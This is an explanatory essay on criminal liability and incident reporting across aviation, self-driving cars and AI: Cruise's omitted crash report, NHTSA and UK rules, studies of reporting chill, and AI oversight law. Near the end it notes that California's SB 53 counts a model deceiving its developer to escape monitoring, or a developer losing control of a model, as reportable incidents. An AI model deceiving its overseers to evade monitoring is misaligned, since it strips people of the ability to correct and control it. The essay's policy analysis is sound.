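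Employed operators can usually report an incident to someone. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, and even Uber's operators could tell a manager, though they risked their jobs by doing so. A Tesla owner who looks up just in time to stop at a red light has no equivalent channel. He can complain about the car to the federal road safety regulator, but he gains no protection by admitting he was looking at his phone. Carmakers must report certain crashes to the same regulator, but drivers have no such duty.

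Prosecuting private drivers is therefore unlikely to reduce voluntary reporting much, because there is so little of it. The greater risk is that drivers will say less after a crash. A car's logs, like the recordings from Haneda, cannot show what anyone was thinking, so a driver can still keep quiet about why he trusted the car or what he expected it to do. After Riad and Butler, a driver who had dropped his phone would have more reason than McGee did to say nothing.

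## Companies punished for misleading crash reports, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

A driver who has crashed can refuse to explain what happened, but the company that built the car's automation may have to file a report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required such reports since 2021. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, paid a civil penalty and a criminal fine because its reports left out the worst part of a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed the same year, protects the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car and makes it a crime for the company to hide safety information.

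### Which crashes American companies must report

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. They apply to named carmakers, software developers and fleet operators.

A listed company must report a crash on a public road if its automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and the crash meets one of these conditions:

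| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

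Under the 30-second rule, a company cannot avoid reporting a crash just because the driver took over at the last moment. If the logs from Katy are accurate, Michael Butler overrode Full Self-Driving only seconds before he hit Martha Avila's house, so Tesla would still have had to report the crash.

Until 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and file an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash.

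The five days start when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story it has not checked. But a carmaker whose cars send back little data may never hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies with better data may therefore report more crashes. This gives companies some reason not to look closely for crashes, much as the lack of a risk study made Andrés Cortabitarte harder to convict in Spain.

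NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential, including the written account of the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public can learn from records with these gaps. Cruise left the dragging out of its written account.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this.

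Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and most of the times given below come from its report.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 pm | The crash |
| 3 October, 3:45 am | An engineer tells colleagues in a chat channel that the car moved again after stopping, and that he believes the woman was under it |
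| 6:45 am | Senior leaders decide not to change a press statement that does not mention the dragging |
| 10:30 am | Staff play the full video to NHTSA on a call, but the connection fails at key moments and nobody describes the dragging |
| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 pm | Cruise files its one-day report without mentioning the dragging |
| 11 October | Cruise files its ten-day report, which also omits the dragging |
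| 24 October | California suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| 3 November | Cruise files a report that describes the dragging |

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the call with NHTSA. According to the findings Cruise published, its leaders wanted to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. They were also preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The plan worked once, when San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the video that afternoon without technical problems and asked about the dragging.

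Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise was paying the firm, but the conclusion is plausible, since few companies planning a cover-up would send the regulator a video of what they meant to hide. But Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The admission is partly compatible with the firm's conclusion, which was mainly about the briefings, because the charge was about the written report. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial.

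The paralegal who filed the ten-day report had checked for updates, but nobody had said to add the dragging, so the report left it out.

### Who paid for the omission

| Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended the driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 settlement |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
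| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The commission's figure comes from Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to report every 90 days on where its cars were driving, changes to their software and any traffic violations, and to plan how to make its crash reports more objective. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

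The criminal case ended in November 2024 with a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Prosecutors can revive the charge if it does not. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said one of its reasons for settling was that Cruise had made sure the employees it identified as responsible no longer worked there.

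Nine people left Cruise in December 2023, including leaders of the legal, government affairs, commercial operations, and safety and systems teams. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications also left after the crash. Only the company was criminally charged, and the consent order released current and former staff from civil penalties over Cruise's reports. None of those who left had to wait years for a criminal case to end, as Rafaela Vasquez did.

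The investigation may also have lost some evidence because of the departures. Cruise's remote assistance operators, who help its cars from a distance, were its closest equivalent to frontline operators that night. In Cruise's internal review, one recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts only after Cruise's large layoffs in December. One of the operators then declined an interview, and the other did not reply.

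### Punishing the error and punishing the report

None of the fines was for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to address the software error, and NHTSA kept its separate safety investigation open.

This separation matters in the model of the choice to report. The model starts with a 3% risk of punishment after a report and a 1% risk after silence, so reporting must bring a benefit of more than 2 to be worthwhile.

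If the authorities punish errors twice as often, the risk of punishment doubles to 6% for people who report and 2% for those who stay quiet. The benefit needed to make reporting worthwhile rises to 4, so fewer people would report. If the authorities punish only the concealment, so that somebody who hides an error faces four times the risk of punishment once it comes out, the risk of staying quiet rises to 4%. Reporting is then safer than staying quiet, even for somebody who gains nothing else from it.

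NHTSA was almost certain to discover the dragging because it already had the video. Cruise therefore gained little by leaving the dragging out of its report, and a larger penalty might not have changed what it did. The model assumes that somebody weighs the risks, but Cruise's leaders were thinking mostly about the morning's news coverage, and the paralegal does not seem to have known there was a choice. Better procedures, such as requiring somebody who had seen the video to approve the report, would probably have helped more.

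Punishing omissions also has a drawback, because a company that fears prosecution over its wording may let lawyers write everything and stop calling the regulator informally. The reporting order reduces this danger by letting companies file incomplete reports if they explain the gaps and add new information later. NHTSA's complaint was that Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

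### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

Cruise's car had nobody in the driving seat, but many self-driving cars will have a person there who can take over. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act*, passed in May 2024, sets out what that person is responsible for. The government can authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anybody monitoring it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would not qualify while its driver has to watch the road.

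An authorisation must also state how the feature switches on and off and where it may operate, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers".

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" if she can control the car but is not controlling it while the authorised feature is on. Section 47 provides that she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car ran a red light and killed someone, as Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla did, prosecutors could not charge her with the driving offence. The Act would not protect Riad himself, because Autopilot was only driver assistance.

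This immunity from prosecution covers only the driving. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other legal duties, such as having insurance and staying sober. Under section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she keeps the immunity if the government withdraws the car's authorisation and she was still relying on it. Without that rule, she could become a criminal suspect because of a decision she had not heard about.

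Responsibility for how the car drives passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", listed on a public register. According to the law firm SHMA, a car that can travel without a user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator overseeing it. Cruise's robotaxis would have been in this group.

Most of these rules had no legal effect when Parliament passed them. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the whole scheme for authorising cars and regulating companies as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, and the August 2024 text marked the user-in-charge rules the same way. In June 2025 the government said it planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no driver in Britain has the immunity yet.

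### A handover request that the user misses

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and approaches roadworks that its authorisation does not cover. It gives the user-in-charge 15 seconds to take over, a request the Act calls a "transition demand". She is watching a film and does not respond.

She is still immune during the 15 seconds, and the car must keep driving safely and legally. If it hits a road worker in the tenth second, the question is whether the company's system was safe enough. When the time runs out, her immunity ends and prosecutors can treat her as the driver. But the company must also have designed the car to cope safely if nobody takes over, perhaps by slowing down and stopping.

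If the car stops in a live lane and a lorry runs into it, both the user-in-charge and the company may have to answer for the crash. Prosecutors could argue that a careful driver would have responded to the request to take over, and the regulator could ask the company why its car stopped there. In Tempe, the software delayed braking for a second without alerting Vasquez, but she had a duty to be watching throughout. A British user-in-charge would have no such duty before a request to take over.

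Her defence may depend on whether the alert worked. If it made no sound, or came three seconds before the roadworks, the fault would lie mainly with the company. The car's logs should show when it sent the alert, but the company will probably hold them, as Tesla held the data in the Benavides case. The logs are unlikely to show whether she understood the alert.

People who have been told they need not watch the road may take some time to work out what is happening when the car asks them to take over. Even Alfred Dorris, who was driving his tram himself, said he had lost track of which way he was going. A court would be too strict if it expected the user-in-charge to react like somebody who had been driving all along, and she could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over. A longer warning period would help, and the company would be responsible for designing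 the car to provide one.

### Withheld information and inspectors who do not assign blame

The Act makes it an offence for a company to give the government false safety information or to withhold information it should have provided. The offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also nominate an individual responsible for the information, who can be prosecuted too. Cruise's ten-day report shows why a nominated individual is useful, since a paralegal who had not been told what was missing handled it.

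If Cruise had left the dragging out of a compulsory report in Britain, prosecutors could have considered the basic offence. The aggravated offence probably would not have applied, because the woman was injured before the omission. It would fit a company that hid a known braking fault that later killed somebody.

The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving cars. Their task is to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. They would do roughly what the Rail Accident Investigation Branch does for trains and trams.

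After a missed handover, the inspectors would want to know what the user-in-charge saw and heard, and whether she mistook the alert for something else. But she would be a suspect from the moment her immunity ended, so a lawyer might advise her to say little. The Act protects her well when the car makes a mistake on its own, but less well when only she can explain what went wrong.

### Small fines and the loss of a licence

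Cruise's three payments came to $2,112,500. General Motors, with about $187 billion in revenue in 2024, took in that much roughly every six minutes. Courthouse News reported that officials attributed the relatively light criminal punishment to Cruise's prompt internal investigation and cooperation. A large company could conclude that it can afford the penalty for leaving something out of a report, as long as it cooperates if anyone notices.

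The way the law calculates penalties adds to this problem. Under the 2025 order, a company can owe up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise corrected its first report after 31 days and its second after 23. At the 2025 rate, the maximum for those 54 days would be about $1.5 million, which is about what Cruise paid, although NHTSA did not say how it set the amount. One false report would have to go uncorrected for more than 13 years to reach the limit.

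Regulators can, however, take away a company's permission to operate. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, according to Fortune (2024). A suspension like this costs a company whose whole business is driverless cars far more than a $1.5 million penalty. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, though, it cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, not the suspension. The British Act similarly lets regulators issue compliance notices and fines, and suspend or withdraw a licence or authorisation for severe or repeated breaches, according to the law firm Ashfords.

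California suspended Cruise both because it considered the cars a danger to the public and because Cruise had failed to disclose information, so other companies cannot tell how much of the suspension was for the incomplete account. If a company thinks it will lose its permit because of the crash alone, it has less reason to be candid. A regulator could help by announcing in advance that it will count a full and prompt report in the company's favour when deciding whether to suspend a permit.

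Withdrawing a licence also works only where the company needs one. Uber had no permit for Arizona to withdraw in 2018, and American carmakers can sell driver assistance without a permit like the one Cruise lost. A company such as Tesla, which sells driver assistance to millions of private owners, is therefore more likely to be fined for a misleading crash report.

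## Whether prosecution reduces reporting, and the case for prosecuting

Regulators could see what Cruise had left out of its crash reports because they had the video, but when frontline operators report less after a colleague's trial, there is usually nothing to compare their reports with. Suppose air traffic controllers make 1,000 errors a year and report 400 of them, and after a trial their reports fall to 200. They may be hiding errors they used to report, or they may be making half as many errors, so a union could cite the fall as proof that prosecution does harm and a prosecutor could cite it as proof that punishment works.

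### When the counts mislead

After a strike in 1981, the US government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers. The FAA then often cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many had never reached the database. According to Moore (1987) in *Aviation Safety*, the FAA corrected its counts from 286 reports to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Pilots had been reporting more near misses every year, but the agency had failed to record many of them.

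Reported controller errors rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed most of the increase to a non-punitive programme started in July 2008 to encourage controllers to report safety problems, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2012). A later report from the same office, *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), tested that explanation at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where software had been detecting errors automatically for years. The count there rose by 39%, even though a promise not to punish controllers cannot change what software detects.

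| Source of the increase | Additional errors |
|---|---|
| Centres with automatic detection (353 to 489) | 136 |
| Southern California landings that the FAA reclassified as errors after withdrawing a waiver | 147 |
| All other causes and facilities | 370 |
| Total | 653 |

If true errors at the other facilities also rose by 39%, that would account for about 340 of the remaining 370, leaving only about 30 to attribute to the new programme. This is a rough check, since errors there may have risen more slowly. Still, about half of the events that controllers reported through the programme were missing from the FAA's official database, so managers had not known about them.

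Managers can distort the figures too. The auditors recalled that supervisors at Dallas/Fort Worth had deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as non-events.

### What a convincing study would compare

A good study would need a count of errors that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report them, such as the one from the high-altitude centres. Researchers could then work out what share of those errors controllers reported before and after a prosecution, and compare the change with that at a similar workplace where nobody had been on trial. If the share fell from 40% to 20% where the prosecution took place and from 40% to 36% at the other workplace, the prosecution probably lowered the share reported by about 16 percentage points.

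Choosing a comparison workplace would be difficult because prosecutors usually act after a frightening incident, which can itself change how people work and what they report. The best comparison would be between two services that had similar incidents, only one of which led to charges. Differences between national laws might provide such pairs, since a near-collision that is a crime in Switzerland may not be one elsewhere.

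Researchers would also have to read the reports and judge whether people had become less willing to explain themselves. Automatic detection may help here too. Houtman cites a 1987 study by Michal Tamuz, who found that after computers began catching easily measured violations, pilots also filed many more reports of dangers the computers could not detect.

No published study seems to have made the full comparison. The research that goes beyond single cases consists mostly of interviews and surveys.

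### What Dutch pilots and controllers said

Hans Houtman spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before investigating incidents for LVNL. For his thesis, which Sidney Dekker supervised, he conducted 57 interviews with pilots, controllers, police, lawyers, judges and others. He also approached student pilots with a questionnaire and collected 35 responses. He found most of his interviewees through personal contacts, so the results help explain how people think about prosecution but not how common each opinion is.

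He asked pilots and controllers who had been through a judicial investigation whether people shared less safety information afterwards. Five said yes, five said nothing had changed, and eight did not know. Two Dutch airlines that had been through judicial investigations after accidents, one of which led to a prosecution, also told him they had seen no fall in reports. One airline added that its own campaign for more reporting might have hidden an effect.

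These results contrast with the fall of about 40% among the Schiphol controllers. Houtman suggests that controllers work alongside many colleagues and hear about a case quickly, while a pilot may fly with the same person for days. Pilots may also gain little by staying silent because airliners record so much. Some of Houtman's interviewees said they reported incidents because the aircraft's systems would have revealed them anyway. In the model of the choice to report, those pilots face a high q, so a prosecution would have less effect on them.

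Houtman concludes that his study proved judicial investigations lead to fewer reports. The study supports only the narrower claim that many operators see such investigations as a threat. He calls fear of repercussions, especially prosecution, the most common reason for not reporting, but also writes that interviewees seldom mentioned it first. Other interviewees cited paperwork, shame or the belief that nothing would change.

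He also found that most operators did not know their legal position. A 28-year-old pilot told him she would answer the police honestly after a hypothetical mid-air collision, and was appalled to learn that they might arrest her for manslaughter. People who had been through real investigations said they had withheld no safety information from the police or the safety investigators. Operators cannot fear prosecution if they do not know it is possible, so a chilling effect may begin only when they learn of the risk from a colleague's case.

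### What aircraft engineers said

*Procedural justice for all* (Woodlock, 2022) surveyed licensed aircraft maintenance engineers, who certify that an aircraft is fit to fly after repairs. In 2019 their professional associations sent the questionnaire to about 1,211 engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal. Of these, 227 (19%) replied, and the analysis covers the 187 who worked in commercial air transport.

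The study examined what made engineers support aviation rules and the authorities that enforce them. One set of questions covered fair procedure, including whether employers gave timely feedback on reports. Another measured "legal anxiety", meaning worry about the legal consequences of reporting for oneself, colleagues or the employer.

Fair procedure had a standardised coefficient of 0.413, meaning that an engineer who scored one standard deviation higher on it would typically score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on support for the rules, other factors being equal. Adding legal anxiety to the analysis explained only another 0.2% of the differences in support between engineers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.578).

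| | Norway | Sweden | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in the analysis | 64 | 62 | 61 |
| Never use their employer's reporting system | 3% | 3% | 34% |
| Use it occasionally or frequently | 72% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Coefficient for fair procedure, with legal anxiety included | 0.312 | 0.615 | Not significant |

Woodlock measured support for the rules, not the number of reports, so his results do not show that fear of the law leaves reporting unaffected. He also treated answers to the questions on fair procedure as missing for engineers who had never reported anything, which excluded anyone whom fear had kept from ever reporting. His published statistics imply that the Portuguese regression included only 37 of the country's 61 engineers.

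The national differences fit a chilling effect. Portuguese engineers were five and a half times as likely as Swedish ones to worry about legal accountability when they submitted reports, and they reported far less. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of fear from that of other national differences. Woodlock points to lower trust in legal institutions in Portugal.

The engineers also ranked their reasons for reporting. A professional duty to keep aviation safe came first in all three countries, and fear of the consequences of not reporting came last. In the model, harsher penalties for concealment should produce more reports, but these answers suggest the effect may be small. The engineers may, however, have preferred to describe themselves as dutiful rather than frightened.

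The evidence from medicine is no clearer. Nurses described fear after RaDonda Vaught's conviction, but the available report counts showed no drop clearly caused by the verdict.

### How often prosecutors bring charges

AIN's *Criminalization of Aviation Accidents Is a Genuine Concern* reports 57 prosecutions of aviation professionals worldwide between 1956 and 2009, or about one a year, a figure taken from the book *Flying in the Face of Criminalization*. The total cannot show whether prosecution was becoming more common, and nobody seems to have published a comparable worldwide count for the years since.

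The figure almost certainly omits minor cases. The Dutch aviation prosecutor told Houtman that police had sent him 43 cases between 2005 and 2008. Suspects settled 40 of them by paying a sum he proposed, and the other three went to court. Most of the cases involved private and leisure flying.

More recent research also suggests that trials are unusual. Choi (2025), in *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases*, examined the United States, Britain and South Korea, and found little case law. Choi dropped South Africa, which an earlier version had included, for lack of prosecutions. When pilots breach flight rules, authorities often suspend their licences instead of prosecuting them.

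Even rare prosecutions can frighten people if they last long enough. In 2006 a business jet collided with an airliner over the Amazon, and all 154 people on the airliner died. Brazil detained the jet's two American pilots for 71 days, and the criminal case against them continued until June 2024, when a judge dismissed it because the time limit had expired. Woodlock mentions an engineer who spent eight years contesting his responsibility for the 2005 Helios Airways crash. A Greek court convicted him of manslaughter by negligence, and he won on appeal.

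### The warning to ICAO

The Flight Safety Foundation's 2019 paper for ICAO's assembly, by Shahidi, gives no figures to support its warning that a chilling effect is likely. Its main evidence is aviation's safety record of fewer than three accidents per million flights, which it credits largely to people's willingness to cooperate with investigators. That record is a good reason to value cooperation, but it is little evidence of how much prosecution reduces cooperation, since the industry achieved it while some countries were prosecuting pilots and controllers.

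The paper's conclusions are more certain than its evidence supports. It concludes that, outside cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings "will" harm safety and are against the public interest. Taken literally, that includes a bereaved family's claim for compensation. The foundation accepts criminal prosecution in some cases of wilful misconduct or extreme recklessness, so its disagreement with prosecutors is mostly about ordinary negligence and who decides whether conduct was worse than that.

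### What a prosecution can do for victims

Many people believe that someone who causes a death through carelessness should answer for it, whatever the effect on future accidents. The usual reply is that punishment cannot deter a slip, an unintended action such as pressing the wrong button. This does not answer the victims' argument, because they want justice for what has already happened.

If punishment is justified because it is deserved, it should depend on how blameworthy the person was. But the Dutch prosecutor told Houtman that casualties were his first criterion for continuing an investigation. If two controllers made the same slip, only the one whose aircraft collided would probably face a full inquiry. The prosecutor's approach is not unusual, since criminal law often treats causing a death as worse than risking one. But a death also makes the danger look more obvious than it was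 at the time, which can make an ordinary slip look like gross negligence.

Families also want different things. Charlene Murphey's husband reportedly wanted the maximum sentence for RaDonda Vaught, while Jesús Domínguez did not want the Santiago train driver to go to prison. A public inquiry that can question managers might satisfy a family that mainly wants an explanation, but it would not satisfy one that wants punishment. Wanting punishment is reasonable when an operator knowingly took a serious risk.

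### The pilot and the bus driver

Prosecutors also appeal to equality. If a bus driver can face charges after a fatal mistake, it seems unfair to exempt a pilot because airlines have a better reporting system. The bus driver may also earn less and have less influence over lawmakers. Houtman replies that aviation is much more heavily regulated than road traffic, but this is a weak defence because the heavier rules partly reflect the number of lives at risk.

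It would be better to protect reports from any profession. A bus company can also collect accounts of near misses, and its drivers could have the same limits as pilots on how their reports can be used against them. Equal treatment may even help pilots in some cases. Defence lawyers told Houtman that prosecutors often drop road cases when the driver has already suffered severely, but pursue similar cases in aviation.

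Dutch lawyers use the German term *Garantenstellung* for the greater responsibility that the law places on people with special skills. A court may therefore judge a trained pilot more strictly than an amateur. This makes sense for decisions that training improves, such as whether to fly into a storm, but less sense for slips, because experts do much of their work by habit and can press the wrong button as a result.

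The equality argument is related to public trust. Professions that want to handle their own errors need the public to trust them not to hide serious wrongdoing. A judge told Houtman that organisations may create distrust and provoke an overreaction by trying to keep prosecutors out. Vanderbilt's handling of Murphey's death shows why people might be suspicious. The public cannot know that an error was only a slip until somebody independent has examined it.

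An independent examination does not have to end in charges. Woodlock's study builds on research, much of it about policing, which found that people are more willing to accept an authority's decisions when they think the process is fair. Families might accept a decision not to prosecute if someone has listened to them and explained the decision. But Houtman's interviewees said that the threat of a judicial investigation, more than prosecution itself, kept people from reporting. Prosecutors can reduce that fear by deciding quickly. The Dutch prosecutor's policy was to stop investigating as soon as it was clear that a criminal investigation would achieve nothing.

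### Slips, choices and deterrence

The argument about slips most directly counters the claim that prosecution makes people more careful. Nobody decides to misread a label, so the threat of prison cannot deter it. Houtman describes a Dutch airline captain whom a disciplinary board punished in 1969 for entering a runway by mistake. Crews still made similar mistakes at the same spot over the next 40 years. Houtman credits safety investigations and the improvements that followed with reducing the number of these mistakes. One location is weak evidence, and he acknowledges that some kinds of accident recur despite safety investigations.

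But people often make a slip more likely through choices that the threat of prosecution could influence. Rafaela Vasquez chose to stream a television show while supervising a test car. Other operators choose to drink before a shift or to skip a check that takes a few seconds. Prosecution probably deters choices like these, if it deters anything, and a law aimed at them would not cover most honest errors.

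There is little evidence that prosecution deters operators. Woodlock describes a study in which Cengiz Mesut Bükeç and Ender Gerede interviewed managers at seven Turkish aircraft maintenance companies. Most of the managers thought disciplinary rules and punishment were necessary, but that is their opinion, not a measurement of deterrence.

Prosecutions are also rare, which weakens both sides' claims. If an operator thinks a trial is too unlikely to worry about, the threat will neither make him more careful nor stop him from reporting. Otherwise, the threat probably affects reporting more than carelessness. Someone who looks at his phone usually expects nothing to happen and may not think about prosecution, whereas someone deciding whether to report an error already knows that something went wrong and has time to consider the consequences.

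The sizes of the two effects matter too. Suppose that one report in 200 leads to a repair that prevents an accident. If prosecution cut the number of reports from 400 to 240 a year, roughly the fall at Schiphol, there would be an average of 0.8 more accidents a year. A prosecutor who relies on deterrence would need to prove that it prevents at least that many. Nobody has good estimates of how many accidents either reporting or deterrence prevents.

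### Who decides what counts as gross negligence

Both sides generally agree that prosecutors should charge people for gross negligence, but they often mean different things by it. Houtman found that lawyers rely on earlier court decisions, while operators have a vaguer idea based on their work. He describes a tail strike, in which the rear of an aircraft scrapes the runway. The authorities pursued the pilot, but Houtman says people in aviation considered the pilot's behaviour normal in an abnormal situation.

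Choi notes that the American federal offences of murder and manslaughter do not mention how pilots should fly. A pilot might depart from the flight rules because she thinks it is safer, with no clear way of knowing in advance whether a court would decide that she took too great a risk.

When Houtman did his research, one prosecutor handled all aviation cases in the Netherlands. He knew the field, but the approach could change with whoever held the job, and he had introduced a new policy after taking it about a year earlier. He doubted the value of expert witnesses because each side could find one who disagreed with the other side's. Defence lawyers wanted a senior colleague to review each of his decisions to prosecute.

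Leaving the decision to the profession also has problems. Woodlock summarises research by Sam Cromie and Franziska Bott, who asked staff at six sites of an aircraft maintenance company to judge colleagues' conduct. Engineers and managers recommended milder discipline than operational staff, and experienced employees were milder than junior ones. Staff at North American sites were harsher than those in Europe. The choice of panel members could therefore change the decision.

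A prosecutor advised by practitioners from another organisation seems the best compromise. The advisers could first assess the conduct without being told whether anyone died, which would limit the influence of hindsight. Withholding the outcome would be impossible after a famous crash, but it could work for most near misses, which never reach the news.

Another approach is to change what the prosecutor has to prove. The Dutch legal scholar van Dijk, whose 2008 work Houtman summarises, would limit criminal negligence mainly to people who knew they were breaking a rule. That would protect the Schiphol trainee, who believed the runway was clear, and still cover a driver who knowingly breaks a rule by watching a video. But someone who never bothers to learn the rules could escape punishment, so the law would have to treat a professional's failure to learn them as a fault in itself.

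## AI incident reporting laws and the people who oversee AI systems

AI incident reporting laws focus on companies and leave the criminal courts to decide what counts as gross negligence. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a public authority. None of these laws protects employees who report their own mistakes.

### Who is on duty when an AI system fails

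Frontline operators of AI systems include clinicians who check a system's advice, employees assigned to oversee a system, and engineers who approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them. An agent works towards a goal over many steps and can use tools such as email or a company's databases.

A clinician who accepts wrong advice is in a fairly familiar legal position. If a radiologist agrees with software that has missed a tumour, a court would probably ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. Prosecutors asked the jury a similar question about Hadiza Bawa-Garba and the early blood test.

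The EU AI Act creates a newer role for staff who oversee high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, policing and essential services, and the safety parts of some products. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when she is relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If companies followed both articles fully, few overseers would become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over.

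Engineers who supervise agents may have much less control than their job title suggests. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's autonomy as a spectrum. At one end, the agent writes code that would expose private data, and a human presses "approve". At the other, a user lets the agent run continuously, and its insecure code takes effect without review. In the second case, no frontline operator is present, so prosecutors would have to look at whoever set the agent's permissions.

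The paper also distinguishes the autonomy that designers intended an agent to have from the autonomy it had in practice. An engineer who receives hundreds of approval requests a day may be supervising very little, even though the records show that she approved them all. An agent may also work through the engineer's own account. If it deletes a customer database, the log could list her as the person who deleted it, so the paper recommends that incident reports record whose identity the agent was using.

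### An experiment on felt responsibility

Some companies make oversight easier by letting software narrow the overseer's choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a person's sense of responsibility. They had 280 people recruited online each supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights, and kept 274 in the analysis. Something went wrong in every flight, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI left all six available. For others, it greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

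The researchers arranged for the last flight to crash whatever the participant did. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had known less and had less influence on the crash. Ratings did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. All the groups rated the AI developer's responsibility about equally, so the participants with one action did not shift the blame to the developer.

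The group with one action also made the best and fastest decisions, unsurprisingly, since the AI had left them only the right answer in the earlier flights. Cutting the choices from six to four or two did not improve accuracy. The only design that made the drone safer therefore left the overseer with no real decision. Participants could still reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and rejecting could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that such oversight should not satisfy the AI Act.

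The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and the study did not measure whether they would report an error. Feeling less responsible could make someone more willing to describe what happened, because she is less ashamed. It could also make her think that reporting is someone else's job. A court could still find her responsible, since a prosecutor could point out that she had a "reject" button and did not use it.

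### What companies must report, and when

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established that the system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten if somebody died. The limit is two days for infrastructure disruption and for widespread breaches of EU law.

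The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to alert the provider and the authorities.

The American laws cover far fewer companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four events that the act treats as a "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The second is death or injury caused by the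 developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

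| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Events | Listed harms that have happened | Listed harms, and some deception by a model | As in California |
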